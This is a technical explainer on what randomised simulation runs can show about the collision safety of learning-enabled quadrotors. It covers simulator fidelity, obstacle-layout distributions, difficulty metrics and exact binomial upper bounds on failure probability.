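# What randomised simulation can show about the safety of learning-enabled quadrotors

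## What is being tested, and what does one simulated run record?

A quadrotor is a small aircraft lifted and steered by four rotors. It has no wings or rudder, so it moves only by changing the speeds of its four motors, and an onboard computer must correct those speeds many times a second to keep it in the air. In some quadrotors, a neural network does part of this work. These quadrotors are called learning-enabled because the behaviour of at least one part, such as perception or control, comes from training on data instead of from rules an engineer wrote.

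Developers often test learning-enabled quadrotors in simulation before flying them. They place obstacles at random, let the simulated vehicle attempt its task, repeat this perhaps a hundred times and count the collisions. How strongly a count of zero supports a claim of safety depends on what the simulator computed in each run and what the developers treated as a collision.

### The control loop and its learned parts

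A quadrotor flies by repeating a loop. In PX4, an open-source autopilot common on research quadrotors, an estimator combines sensor readings into a state estimate, which gives the vehicle's position, velocity and attitude (the direction and amount of its tilt). A controller compares that estimate with a target value and outputs a correction. A mixer translates the correction into a command for each motor. The motors change speed, the vehicle moves, and the sensors take new readings. Most drivers for the inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, sample at 1,000 Hz (times per second) and publish at 250 Hz. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* show that the controller is itself a chain of loops, with an outer loop for position and inner loops for attitude and rotation rate.

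The policy is the rule, here usually a neural network, that turns what the quadrotor senses into commands. Policies differ in how much of the control loop they replace. The experimental module in PX4's *Neural Networks* replaces every controller and the mixer, taking in 15 numbers (position error, orientation, velocity and rotation rate) and outputting four motor forces. Many research policies instead output a total thrust and three rotation rates, and leave the motor speeds to a conventional low-level controller. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fly through gaps this way in *Vision-Based End-to-End Learning for UAV Traversal of Irregular Gaps*, running the policy at 30 Hz and the low-level controller at 1,000 Hz. The drone policy in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outputs only velocities, leaving more to conventional code. Learning can also be limited to perception.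 In the quadrotor tests of *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting* (2025), a network marks the gate in the camera image and a classical controller steers towards the middle of the marked area, because the hardware could not run two networks in sequence fast enough.

An inspector can tell very little from reading a learned component. Certification of ordinary aircraft software relies on tracing code to requirements and measuring how much of the code the tests exercise. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, explain why neither works well for neural networks. The weights, the numbers that training adjusts, mean nothing to a human reader, so there is little to trace. And since every input activates all the neurons to some degree, a single test case can reach 100% coverage. For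 a network that steers through windows, one image of one window could be enough. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, argue that analysing a model in isolation is not sufficient for safety-critical aircraft, because its interactions with other components and with the surroundings are hard to predict.

On a quadrotor those interactions form a feedback loop. If the network misjudges the window's position by a few centimetres, the vehicle drifts off course, the next image shows the window from a position the training data may not cover, and the next command may be worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied policies that learn only from recordings of an expert. They proved that in some control problems, even though disturbances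 die out exponentially fast, a smooth, deterministic imitator makes errors in execution that exceed its error on the recordings by a factor exponential in the number of steps. When they simulated such a system, both random commands and no commands at all eventually did better than every learned policy.

That result does not hold when the expert's recordings spread widely enough over the possible states, and it does not cover policies that train by acting in a simulator, as Zhang and colleagues' policy does. Still, it suggests that a low average error on stored images is poor evidence of a safe flight, so the test has to run in closed loop from start to finish.

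### What a simulator computes

A simulator models the air, the airframe and the sensors numerically. It stores the vehicle's state and advances it in short time steps. In each step, it takes the current command, calculates the forces and derives the acceleration. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the acceleration *a* is the thrust along the vehicle's tilted axis, divided by the mass, minus gravity and a drag term proportional to velocity. Over a step of length Δ*t*, the velocity *v* becomes *v* + *a*Δ*t* and the position *p* becomes *p* + *v*Δ*t* + ½*a*Δ*t*². The simulator updates the attitude from the rotation rates in a similar way. It then produces the next sensor readings and checks for contact.

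The simulator usually updates the physics more often than the policy acts. In *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation* (2026), the physics runs at 500 Hz and the policy at 50 Hz, so each command holds for ten physics steps. That simulator also models the battery, aerodynamic effects and a command delay of 40 ms, in which a quadrotor flying at 3 m/s travels 12 cm. If the quadrotor has only a few centimetres of clearance beside a window, a simulator without the delay may miss collisions caused by late corrections.

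*Flightmare* (Song, Naji and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the simulator of that name, notes that speed, physical accuracy and realistic images conflict. A simplified simulator keeps little more than the equations of motion and computes many vehicles in parallel. Flightmare reached over 200,000 steps per second this way on a laptop. At that rate, 100,000 five-second runs with a 2 ms time step need 250 million steps and take about 21 minutes, excluding the policy's own computation.

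A policy can perform worse when the equations used to train it omit part of the vehicle's motion. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy on a model that includes the vehicle's rotation and another on a point mass, then tested both in AirSim, a separate and more detailed simulator. At gap tilts below 30°, both policies had attitude errors of about 3° on average. At tilts of 60° to 80°, the error was 11° for the policy trained on the fuller model and 26° for the one trained on the point mass.

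Other simulators run the autopilot itself. PX4's *Simulation* describes software-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real flight code runs on an ordinary computer. A program such as Gazebo, a 3D robotics simulator, sends the code simulated sensor readings and receives motor commands back. The two advance in lockstep, so neither gets ahead of the other. This is much slower. With PX4 and Gazebo, *aerial-autonomy-stack* (2026) reached only several times real-time speed. Even at ten times real time, the same 100,000 runs would take about 14 hours if they ran one after another.

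The choice of simulator can determine whether a run records a safety violation. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation*, Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues (2026) moved a policy from a simplified simulator to Gazebo with PX4, without retraining it, and compared 100 trajectories. The vehicle's deepest intrusion into an obstacle rose from a mean of 0.1 mm to 18.8 mm, with a worst case of 97.1 mm. They attribute the increase to noise and low-level controller behaviour that the simplified simulator leaves out.

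Simulating a policy that uses cameras takes more computation, because the simulator must render an image for every decision. Flightmare rendered up to 230 frames per second, so at 50 images per second of flight the 100,000 runs would have taken some 30 hours. This obstacle has largely gone, as *HyperDrone* (2026) renders millions of frames per second, more than 20 times the throughput of the fastest other quadrotor simulators on the same hardware. Limited computing power is therefore rarely the reason for running only 100 simulations.

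### The window task

Suppose a policy must fly a quadrotor through a window in a wall. Before each run, the simulator draws the window's centre uniformly at random within 1 m of a nominal point. The developers make 100 runs, and the policy flies through the window without a collision every time.

A layout is one arrangement of obstacles or windows, including the start and goal if these also vary. The layout distribution is the probability rule the simulator uses to draw layouts, and choosing it is a substantial decision. A run is one simulated attempt at the task on one layout, and a flight is a real attempt. The example is close to published practice. Zhang and colleagues trained with gaps 3 to 5 m ahead and up to 1 m to either side, and ran 100 trials of each configuration when comparing design choices.

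In the example, only the window's position changes between runs. The quadrotor always starts at rest from the same place, in still air, with noise-free sensors and its nominal mass. A simulation could vary these conditions too. In training, *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026) randomises a small quadrotor's mass by ±10%, its inertia, motor dynamics and thrust by ±20%, and its centre of gravity by ±1 cm. Tan and colleagues also randomise the start position and give the vehicle an initial speed of up to 0.2 m/s. Because the example varies none of these conditions, its 100 runs don't directly show how the quadrotor would handle a gust or a heavier battery.

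### When a run counts as a failure

For every run, the simulator can record the clearance, which is the smallest distance between the vehicle and the obstacle, here the wall around the window. The clearance is negative if they overlap. A run ends in a collision if its clearance is zero or less. Otherwise, the vehicle either reaches the goal on the far side of the window or runs out of time (a timeout). The safety requirement in this example is that no collision occurs, so a timeout fails the task but does not violate the safety requirement. Timeouts still count towards the total number of runs.

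One kind of failure can occur without the other. Tan and colleagues compared several ways of training a policy on the same 10,240 simulated scenarios. Some policies had a fixed penalty weight for coming near obstacles, while Tan and colleagues' own method adjusts the weight during training to meet a set safety limit.

| Training | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal | 5th percentile of clearance |
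|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight 4 | 99.23% | 100% | −66.2 cm |
| Fixed weight 16 | 8.66% | 67.9% | −4.4 cm |
| Fixed weight 32 | 0.29% | 19.4% | +8.1 cm |
| Adjusted weight | 0.44% | 100% | +1.8 cm |

With a weight of 4, the policy reaches the goal in every run but hits an obstacle in nearly all of them. It can do both only because the simulated vehicle passes through obstacles and keeps flying. With a weight of 32, it almost never collides but fails to reach the goal in four runs out of five. The collision rate alone is therefore not enough to judge the policy, since a quadrotor that never took off would also have no collisions.

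The results in the table also depend on how the vehicle's shape is modelled. Tan and colleagues treat the quadrotor as a point, measuring collision and clearance from its centre of mass. The policy with the adjusted weight collided in 0.44% of 10,240 scenarios, or about 45. But its 5th percentile of clearance is 1.8 cm, so in about 512 scenarios the centre of mass came within 1.8 cm of an obstacle or entered it. Any real quadrotor extends further than that from its centre, so counting its body would raise the number of collisions at least elevenfold for the same flights. As a remedy, Tan and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacles that the policy receives as input, which needs no retraining.

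The effect is just as large for a window. Suppose the opening is 60 cm wide and the quadrotor is 40 cm wide and flies level. A point gets through if it crosses within 30 cm of the middle, but the whole body gets through only if its centre crosses within 10 cm. If the sideways errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 cm, the body hits the side in about 5 runs out of 100 and the point in almost none. *Performance-Guided Refinement for Visual Aerial Navigation using Editable Gaussian Splatting* uses a point criterion, counting a crossing as a success if the quadrotor is within 30 cm of the gate's centre when it reaches the gate's plane. This measures aim reasonably well but ignores tilt and any contact just before or after the crossing. In the window example, clearance refers to the whole body at every time step.

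*Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal* (Gerdpratoom, Sun and colleagues, 2026) specifies a task of this kind in full. The vehicle is modelled as a box that tilts with the quadrotor, and the gap is a rectangular opening in a thin frame. A perfectly aligned pass leaves 6 cm on each side, and the roll angle may be off by at most 23°. In a clean traversal, the centre of the box passes through the opening and the box does not intersect the frame at any physics step. Physics steps subdivide the control steps, which run at 100 Hz. At the 5 m/s the quadrotor reaches, it moves 5 cm between control steps, so checking only at those steps could miss a clipped corner. Success requires a clean traversal and then a stable hover at the goal. An episode lasts 500 control steps, or five seconds.

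The policy, which receives outline images of the gap from two simulated cameras, reached a peak success rate of 0.893. At that point in training, at most 10.7% of runs ended in a collision, because the failures may also include runs that passed cleanly and then failed to settle, or ran out of time. An expert policy that received the exact corner positions came close to 1.0, which suggests that most of the shortfall comes from working with images.

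### Failure probability, confidence level and upper bound

The failure probability is the chance that a new run, drawn in the same way as the batch, breaks the safety requirement. In the window example, if the policy and simulator are deterministic, each window position leads to exactly one outcome, so the failure probability is the share of the permitted region in which the window's position causes a collision. This probability is specific to the policy, simulator and layout distribution used. Whether it also describes real flight depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the system behaves in simulation and in the air.

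The developers cannot observe the failure probability directly. They see only 100 outcomes, and even if none is a collision, the probability may not be zero, because the windows that cause collisions may be so rare that none was drawn. From the outcomes, the developers can calculate an upper bound, which is the largest failure probability still compatible with the results at a stated confidence level.

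The confidence level describes how often the procedure would give a true bound if the developers repeated the whole batch many times. At 95% confidence, if they ran a thousand batches and computed a bound from each, they could expect at least about 950 of those bounds to be at or above the real failure probability. The developers have only one batch, and they can't tell from it whether their bound is one of the exceptions.

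## How are obstacle layouts randomised, and what does the choice decide?

The failure probability is a weighted average, the sum of *p*(*x*) × *f*(*x*) over all layouts, where *p*(*x*) is the chance that the simulator draws layout *x* and *f*(*x*) is the chance that the policy collides on it. When positions vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The policy, the vehicle and the physics determine *f*, but the developers choose *p*, sometimes with a single keyword. The drone simulator in *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (2026), for example, has built-in generators for forests, cities, indoor spaces and gates.

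### Common generators

The simplest generator moves a window sideways by 2*u* − 1 metres, where *u* is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so every position from 1 m left to 1 m right is equally likely. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2021) put a 40 m wall 10 m ahead of the quadrotor, with a single opening 0.8 to 1.0 m wide and up to 5 m to either side. They drew ten layouts for each flight speed. In *Learning Visuomotor Quadrotor Flight Through Dynamic Narrow Gaps via Differentiable Simulation*, Bianco, Ren and colleagues (2026) shifted the vehicle's starting point instead, by up to 1 m along each axis.

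If the window can also move up and down, "at random within 1 m" no longer specifies a single distribution. A simulator that spreads the window's centre evenly over a disc of radius 1 m places it within 50 cm of the middle in a quarter of layouts. A simulator that draws a distance evenly between 0 and 1 m, and then a random direction, places it that close in half of layouts. A policy that fails only when the window's centre is more than 90 cm from the middle would fail on 19% of layouts from the first simulator and 10% from the second.

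The usual model for forests is the Poisson forest. Karaman and Frazzoli (2012), in *High-speed Flight in an Ergodic Forest*, define it as one where the number of trees in any region follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the density times the area, and the numbers in separate regions are independent. To generate one, the simulator draws the total number of trees, then places each at a uniformly random point, regardless of where the others are. Loquercio and colleagues used an area of 30 m by 60 m with one tree per 25 m², which gives 72 trees on average and usually between 55 and 90.

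Because each tree is placed independently of the others, some stand very close together. With trunks 60 cm across, as in that forest, four or five pairs per layout overlap or leave less than 40 cm between them. Other stretches are empty. A quadrotor 40 cm wide that flies straight ahead for 40 m gets through if no tree has its centre in a strip 1 m wide, and the chance of that is e^(−40/25), or about 20%. The forest in *FLYINGTRUST* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) has one tree per 49 m², and with the same trunks the chance there would be 44%. A policy that never avoids anything therefore passes a fifth to almost half of these layouts, and a reported success rate includes those layouts.

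Some random layouts may be too hard for any policy. Karaman and Frazzoli proved that a random forest has a critical speed above which a vehicle will eventually hit a tree, even if the position of every tree is known in advance. A high failure rate at high speed in a dense forest is therefore partly due to the layout, not just the policy.

Poisson-disk placement adds a minimum spacing. In its simplest form, the simulator proposes random points one at a time and accepts each only if it is at least a distance *r* from every point already accepted. *AvoidBench* (Yu, de Croon and De Wagter, 2023), a test suite for obstacle avoidance, uses this method with *r* between 2.3 and 5.8 m outdoors. With 60 cm trunks, a spacing of 2.3 m leaves at least 1.7 m between any two trees. If the simulator keeps adding trees until no more fit, the large clearings disappear too. A policy that collides only in gaps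 narrower than 1 m would fail in some Poisson forests but never in forests with this spacing, even at the same number of trees per hectare.

Some generators produce layouts with no way through, and developers often discard them. The task generator in *AirPlayground* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) redraws the start and goal until a path planner can connect them. *Masked Generative Motion Planning with Geometry-Guided Token Search* (2026) keeps only problems that a search algorithm can solve within 60 seconds, so that any later failure is due to the planner being tested. Discarding layouts this way is fair when comparing planners, but it changes the average failure rate in two ways. It removes layouts that have a route if the checker can't find one within its time limit. It also removes blocked layouts, which matter for safety because a quadrotor that finds no route should stop in front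 of the obstacle. Suppose 10% of layouts are blocked, and a policy collides in half of those but in only 1% of the rest. Its failure probability is 5.9% with the blocked layouts and 1% without them.

Loquercio and colleagues chose routes in their city and disaster scenes so that every straight reference route hits at least one obstacle. Blind flight always fails on these routes, so every run tests avoidance, but the failure rate is higher than it would be on routes picked without regard to obstacles.

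### Measures of difficulty

A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the layouts were. AvoidBench computes two measures. The first, traversability, is the average distance the vehicle could fly in a straight line before hitting something, in multiples of its own diameter:

traversability = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / (*n* × *d*)

Here *d* is the vehicle's diameter and each *s* is the free distance from one sampled position in one direction. AvoidBench takes the positions from a regular grid and spaces the directions evenly around a circle, so the result is repeatable. A high value means an easy layout.

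The second measure, relative gap size, applies to Poisson-disk layouts and equals (*r* − *w*) / *d*, where *w* is the average obstacle width and *d* is the quadrotor's size. It is 4.25 for *r* = 2.3 m, 60 cm trunks and a 40 cm quadrotor. If it is below 1, the obstacles are too close together for the quadrotor to pass.

Neither average free distance nor relative gap size is much use for the window task. Average free distance hardly changes when the window moves from the middle of its range to the edge, even if the policy always gets through in the middle and often fails at the edge. It also hardly changes when the opening narrows from 60 to 45 cm, because few of the sampled lines pass through the window. Relative gap size depends on the generator's settings rather than the individual layout, and it has no meaning for a wall with one opening.

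Traversability also does not account for obstacle motion. *Evaluating Dynamic Environment Difficulty for Obstacle Avoidance Benchmarking* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested several planners on 540 simulated maps with moving obstacles. Traversability had a rank correlation of 0.51 with success, where 1 would mean it put the maps in exactly the right order. The paper's own measure, survivability, is the average time before a moving obstacle hits a stationary robot, and its correlation was 0.93. Traversability is still used for static courses. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) grades real indoor courses with it, after rearranging the obstacles at random before each flight.

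Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *FlightBench*, measure difficulty along a guide path from start to goal instead of over the whole map. They use three quantities:

- Traversability obstruction measures narrowness. The software fills the free space along the path with *N* overlapping spheres, each as large as the obstacles and the vehicle's own radius allow. It adds up *R*/*rᵢ* for the smaller half of the spheres and divides by *N*, where *R* is the sensing range and *rᵢ* the radius of a sphere.
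- View occlusion measures how much the obstacles block the camera. At sampled points on the path, the software divides the field of view into parts, takes the distance *sⱼ* to the nearest obstacle in each and adds up *mⱼR*/*sⱼ*. The weights *mⱼ* are larger near the centre of the view. The measure is the average of these sums over the sampled points.
- Angle over length measures sharp turns. It is the sum of e^(*θ*/30°) − 1 over all turns *θ* in the path, divided by the path's length. A single 90° turn adds 19.1 to the sum, while three 30° turns add 5.2 between them.

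When planners received a complete map, their success depended strongly on how narrow the layout was, while vehicles that had to rely on their cameras were strongly affected by how much the obstacles blocked their view. This matters when designing a test for a vision policy, because a layout that looks spacious from above can still hide the next obstacle.

Since obstruction is an average, a single tight spot raises it less on a long path. If the sensing range is 5 m and a path has ten spheres, one of radius 10 cm inside a window and nine of radius 1 m, the obstruction is 7. With a hundred spheres and the same single window, it falls to about 3, though the window is just as easy to hit. All three quantities also depend on the guide path, which the policy may not follow, and none includes flight speed, wind or lighting.

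The AvoidBench and FlightBench scores are mainly of historical interest. In AvoidBench, two conventional planners and a learned one, Agile-Autonomy, each flew 30 trials on each of 30 outdoor maps. Success rose with traversability for all three, and the learned planner did worst. FlightBench ran each method ten times per test. Its three learned methods each succeeded in nine or ten runs of the forest test with the sharpest turns, but in only three to five runs of the corresponding maze test.

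FLYINGTRUST, a successor from 2025, runs its tests in seven kinds of scene with 36 simulated vehicles. NavRL, its only learned method, succeeded in over 80% of forest runs but under 5% of runs in a scene that forces a sudden descent. FLYINGTRUST combines the results into a single score with an explicit weight for each kind of scene, and subtracts a penalty for uneven performance. A policy that succeeds in 80% of runs in one scene and 5% in another averages 42.5% under equal weights, but 72.5% if the easier scene counts nine times as much. AirPlayground, from October 2026, uses 94 reconstructions of real places instead of invented layouts and gives each place the same weight in its scores.

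### One policy, many failure rates

*ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) shows how much the failure rate of one unchanged policy can vary with the layout distribution. The policy flew 128 runs in each of 18 distributions, which differed in the number, shape and clustering of obstacles, the size of the arena and the commanded speed. It never collided among 5 obstacles in a large arena, but it collided in 10.9% of runs among 50 tightly clustered ones. The average collision rate across all 18 distributions was 2.9%.

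Some of this spread is due to chance. Repeating one setting with new random numbers changed the collision rate from 3.9% to 0.8%, or from five collisions to one. But the difference between the tight cluster, with 14 collisions, and the sparse arena, with none, is too large to explain by chance. The choice of layouts also affects which policy looks safer. ClearNav had the lower collision rate overall, but in the tight cluster it collided more often than the older policy it was meant to improve on.

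Changing the proportions within a single range has the same effect. Suppose the window policy fails 40% of the time when the window lies in the outer 5% of its range, and never otherwise. A uniform generator puts 5% of windows there, so the average failure rate is 0.05 × 40% = 2%, and about 13% of 100-run batches would contain no failures. In a building where 30% of the windows lie in that outer band, the failure rate would be 0.30 × 40% = 12%, six times as high, with the same policy, vehicle and physics.

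Failures tend to be more common at the edge of a range. In the real flights of *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), a quadrotor passed through a gap pitched at 30° in all 15 attempts. It succeeded in 80% of attempts at 45° and 73.3% at 60°.

If the developers have kept the window position and outcome of every run, they can calculate the failure rate for the building without running new simulations. They divide the range into zones, compute the failure rate in each, and average those rates, weighting each zone by its share of window positions in the building. This needs enough runs in every zone, but 100 uniform draws put only about five in the outer band.

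Reweighting runs cannot predict how a policy will perform on layouts that the generator never produces. For example, Bianco and colleagues trained two policies on static gaps, one given the gap's exact position and one using features from camera images. The policies succeeded in 100% and 98.9% of runs with static gaps, but in only 31.5% and 6.6% of runs where the gaps swung like a pendulum.

### What random draws leave unvisited

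With each coordinate divided into 20 equal cells, 100 random draws cover one coordinate well but miss most combinations of two or more. If only the sideways offset varies, a given cell stays empty with probability 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the draws usually land in all 20. If the height varies as well, there are 400 combinations. Each stays empty with probability (399/400)^100, or about 78%, so on average 311 of the 400 receive no window. A third coordinate raises the number of combinations to 8,000, of which about 7,900 stay empty.

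Leaving most cells unsampled does not bias the estimated failure rate. Each cell has the same chance of receiving a given draw, so over many batches the dangerous cells appear in proportion to their share of the range. The estimate's accuracy depends on the number of runs and the failure rate itself, and adding coordinates does not reduce it. An opinion poll relies on the same principle when it questions a thousand people and misses most towns.

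What the batch can miss is a small region in which the policy always fails. If the policy collides whenever the window lies in one particular cell of the 400, its failure probability is 0.25%, and 78% of batches contain no window in that cell. As long as the quadrotor meets windows in the same proportions as the simulator drew them, 0.25% is the right figure and the gap in coverage does no harm. In a building where one window in ten sits at that position, the failure rate is 10%, and the batch has most likely given no warning. Coverage therefore matters most when the place of use is uncertain. (Falsification, a deliberate search for failures, is better suited to finding such regions.)

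### Grids, stratified draws and scenario languages

A grid guarantees even coverage. With 100 runs, the developers can test ten sideways offsets at ten heights, spaced 20 cm apart over an area of 2 m by 2 m. A dangerous patch 15 cm across can still lie between the grid points, and repeating the grid won't reveal it. If the simulator is deterministic, repetition also gives the same 100 outcomes, so there is no variation between batches on which to base a confidence level. The number of runs also grows quickly as parameters are added. Ten values for each of five parameters require 100,000 runs, or about 14 hours with PX4 and Gazebo.

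Many studies vary one or two important settings over a grid and draw everything else at random. Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Quadrotor Navigation in Diverse Environments using an Onboard Depth Camera*, flew 50 random trials per planner at each combination of speed and obstacle density. *Task-Driven Closed-Loop Design Optimization of Passively Morphing Quadrotors* (2026) spaces gap widths evenly between 15 and 25 cm and makes 400 runs at each width, which takes about nine hours per vehicle design.

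Reporting results separately for each combination of obstacle number and speed lets readers weight them by the conditions they expect. In *OmniRisk* (2026), a quadrotor avoided a single obstacle moving at 2 m/s in all 50 trials and six obstacles moving at 10 m/s in 84% of trials. The unweighted average over the nine combinations is about 94%, but the 84% figure is more relevant to someone who expects six fast obstacles.

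Stratified sampling keeps the draws random but fixes how many fall in each zone. The developers split the range into zones, or strata, draw at random within each and estimate the overall failure rate as *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *w* is a zone's share in the place of use and each *f* is its measured failure rate. If every zone gets runs in proportion to its share, the estimate is at least as precise as one from plain random draws, apart from rounding. Precision improves more when extra runs go where failures are likely. The estimate of 12% for the building has a typical error of 6 to 7 percentage points with five runs in the outer band of the window's range, and about 2 points with 50. But that leaves only 50 runs for the rest of the range, which weakens the bound on failures there, and the developers must correctly guess beforehand which zone is dangerous.

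Scenario languages help with a different problem, stating the distribution clearly. In Scenic, a programming language for describing scenes, a few lines can set the wall's distance, the distribution of the window's offset and the conditions every scene must meet. The software then draws scenes at random and discards those that break a condition, so the same gaps in coverage and effects of rejection remain. But another team can read the program, object to a line and rerun the test with that line changed. A later tool, ScenicProver, uses such programs in verification.

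### Justifying a distribution from records

The uniform range in the window example was chosen for convenience rather than based on measurements of buildings. Standard forest models need evidence too. Karaman and Frazzoli cite a finding that about 30% of forest inventory plots in Finland were consistent with a Poisson pattern. Forestry researchers also use models in which trees are clustered or spaced apart, so a developer who picks a Poisson forest should be able to support that choice with records from the forest in question.

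For a building, the records might be floor plans, laser scans or a window survey. Suppose inspectors measure 40 windows and find 12 of them, or 30%, in the outer band. With so few windows, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 47%, so the predicted failure rate lies between about 7% and 19%, even if the 40% failure rate within the band is exact. Measuring more windows would narrow this range, but running more simulations would not. The survey should also weight each window by how often the quadrotor will fly through it, since one awkward window on a daily route can matter more than thirty easy ones that the vehicle never uses.

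It makes sense to first measure the obstacle property that affects the result most. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) simulates a four-legged robot walking through random forests. Changing the obstacles' shape or size lowered the success rate by less than ten percentage points, while raising their density to the highest level tested lowered it by tens of points. A quadrotor may respond differently, but a short set of trial runs can rank these properties by their effect before anyone surveys the site.

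Developers can also simulate a real site. For AirPlayground, an operator walked through many of the sites with a handheld laser scanner and cameras, and software turned the recordings into scenes with collision geometry. Scans preserve obstacle arrangements that no simple generator would produce, but each scan covers only one place. One learned policy, ACT, collided in 39% of runs in places it had trained on and in 65% of runs in new places. Thousands of runs in a scan of one warehouse are good evidence about that warehouse as long as its layout stays the same, but much weaker evidence about other warehouses.

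If no records exist, the developers can report the failure rate for each zone without assuming what proportion of windows falls in each. For the window policy, that would be 40% in the outer band and zero elsewhere. The policy's failure rate is then at most 40% for any building whose windows all fall within the tested range.

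## What do one hundred runs without a collision show?

One hundred runs without a collision support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the window policy's failure probability is at most 2.95%. The claim applies to windows that the simulator draws from the same range in the same way. The runs can't rule out a policy that collides once in every 50 runs on average, because it would still have a 13% chance of completing all 100 without a collision.

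### The bound for a clean batch

If runs are independent and each has failure probability *q*, the probability that *n* runs all end without a collision is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For 100 runs, that probability is 90% if *q* is 0.1%, 37% if *q* is 1% and 0.6% if *q* is 5%. A policy that collides in one run in a hundred will therefore often complete 100 runs without a collision, but one that collides in one run in twenty will do so very rarely.

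At 95% confidence, the developers rule out every *q* that would give a clean batch less than 5% of the time. The largest value left is the upper bound:

(1 − *q*)^100 = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, base bounds of this kind on the assumptions that the runs are independent draws from one distribution and that the simulator matches the conditions the robot will meet in use. They accept that neither assumption holds exactly in practice. A bound on the failure probability in simulation requires only the first assumption.

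The bound depends only on the number of runs, the number of failures and the confidence level, so the same 2.95% applies to any policy on any vehicle, from a hand-written controller to a network with millions of weights.

A higher confidence level raises the bound, though slowly. The same clean batch gives 2.3% at 90% confidence, 4.5% at 99% and 6.7% at 99.9%. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) estimated which states a simulated quadrotor can reach after five seconds and checked the estimate on fresh simulations, accepting only a one-in-a-billion chance of a false bound. With 100 fresh simulations, the bound was 18.7%, which is what the formula gives for a clean batch. Developers can also choose the failure probability first and calculate the confidence. For the claim that *q* is at most 1%, 100 clean runs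 give a confidence of 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

A shortcut gives nearly the same bound without a calculator. For small *q*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *q* is close to −*q*, so taking logarithms of (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05 gives −*nq* ≈ −3, or *q* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, credit it to Louis (1981) and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, its origin is unknown and medical authors first discussed it in 1975.

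Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons use the rule when reporting a series of more than 30 patients without complications. The rule is too cautious for smaller numbers. After ten clean runs, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 25.9%. Browne, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*, proposed 3/(*n* + 1.7) instead, which is within about 1% of the exact value for three or more runs.

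Reports of real flights often cover only a small number of flights, all without a collision. The policy in *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025) completed 20 flights, 589 m in all, without a collision. In simulation it failed in 14% of runs, although some of those failures may have been dead ends in maze-like scenes and not collisions. If the 20 real flights count as independent draws, the upper bound on the collision rate is 13.9%, so they barely rule out a rate of 14%.

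### Batches with failures

If *k* of the *n* runs end in a collision, the developers need the probability of seeing *k* collisions or fewer. This is a binomial sum:

P(at most *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) *q*^*j* (1 − *q*)^(*n*−*j*), for *j* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* of the *n* runs fail. The upper bound is the largest *q* for which the sum is still at least δ, where δ is 5% for 95% confidence. This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934. When *k* is zero, the sum reduces to (1 − *q*)^*n*, which gives the bound for a clean batch.

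Vincent and colleagues prove that the bound is false in at most a share δ of batches. For the true *q*, let *k*\* be the smallest number of failures for which the sum reaches δ. Any batch with *k*\* failures or more gives a bound at or above the true *q*. The bound is too low only when a batch has fewer than *k*\* failures, and the probability of that is below δ because the sum first reaches δ at *k*\*. The argument works for every value of *q*, so the developers don't need to know it.

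The table compares this exact bound with the normal bound found in many textbooks, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed failure rate *r*. One standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*).

| Collisions in 100 runs | Exact bound, 95% | Exact bound, 99% | Normal bound, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 4.50% | 0% |
| 1 | 4.66% | 6.45% | 2.64% |
| 2 | 6.16% | 8.14% | 4.30% |

After a clean batch *r* is zero, so the standard error is zero and the normal interval has no width. Its upper bound on the collision probability is then zero, whether the batch had 100 runs or three. Even after one collision in 100 runs, the normal bound is lower than the exact bound after none. The normal interval assumes that the number of failures follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the expected number is around one. If *q* is really 1%, 37% of 100-run batches are clean, and the normal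 bound is wrong for all of them. Vincent and colleagues point out that several popular alternatives, including the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals, do not guarantee the stated confidence either.

A large batch of runs with a few failures can support a stronger claim than a small batch with none. One of Bianco and colleagues' policies, which uses features from camera images to fly through moving gaps, succeeded in 99.3% of 1,000 simulated runs. Counting the other seven runs as failures gives an upper bound of 1.3% on the failure rate, less than half the bound for 100 runs without a failure.

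*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to certify learned policies. Under its rule, a policy is fit for deployment only if the bound is no higher than a set limit, such as 5%. With that limit, 100 runs and 95% confidence, the window policy would pass with one collision and fail with two.

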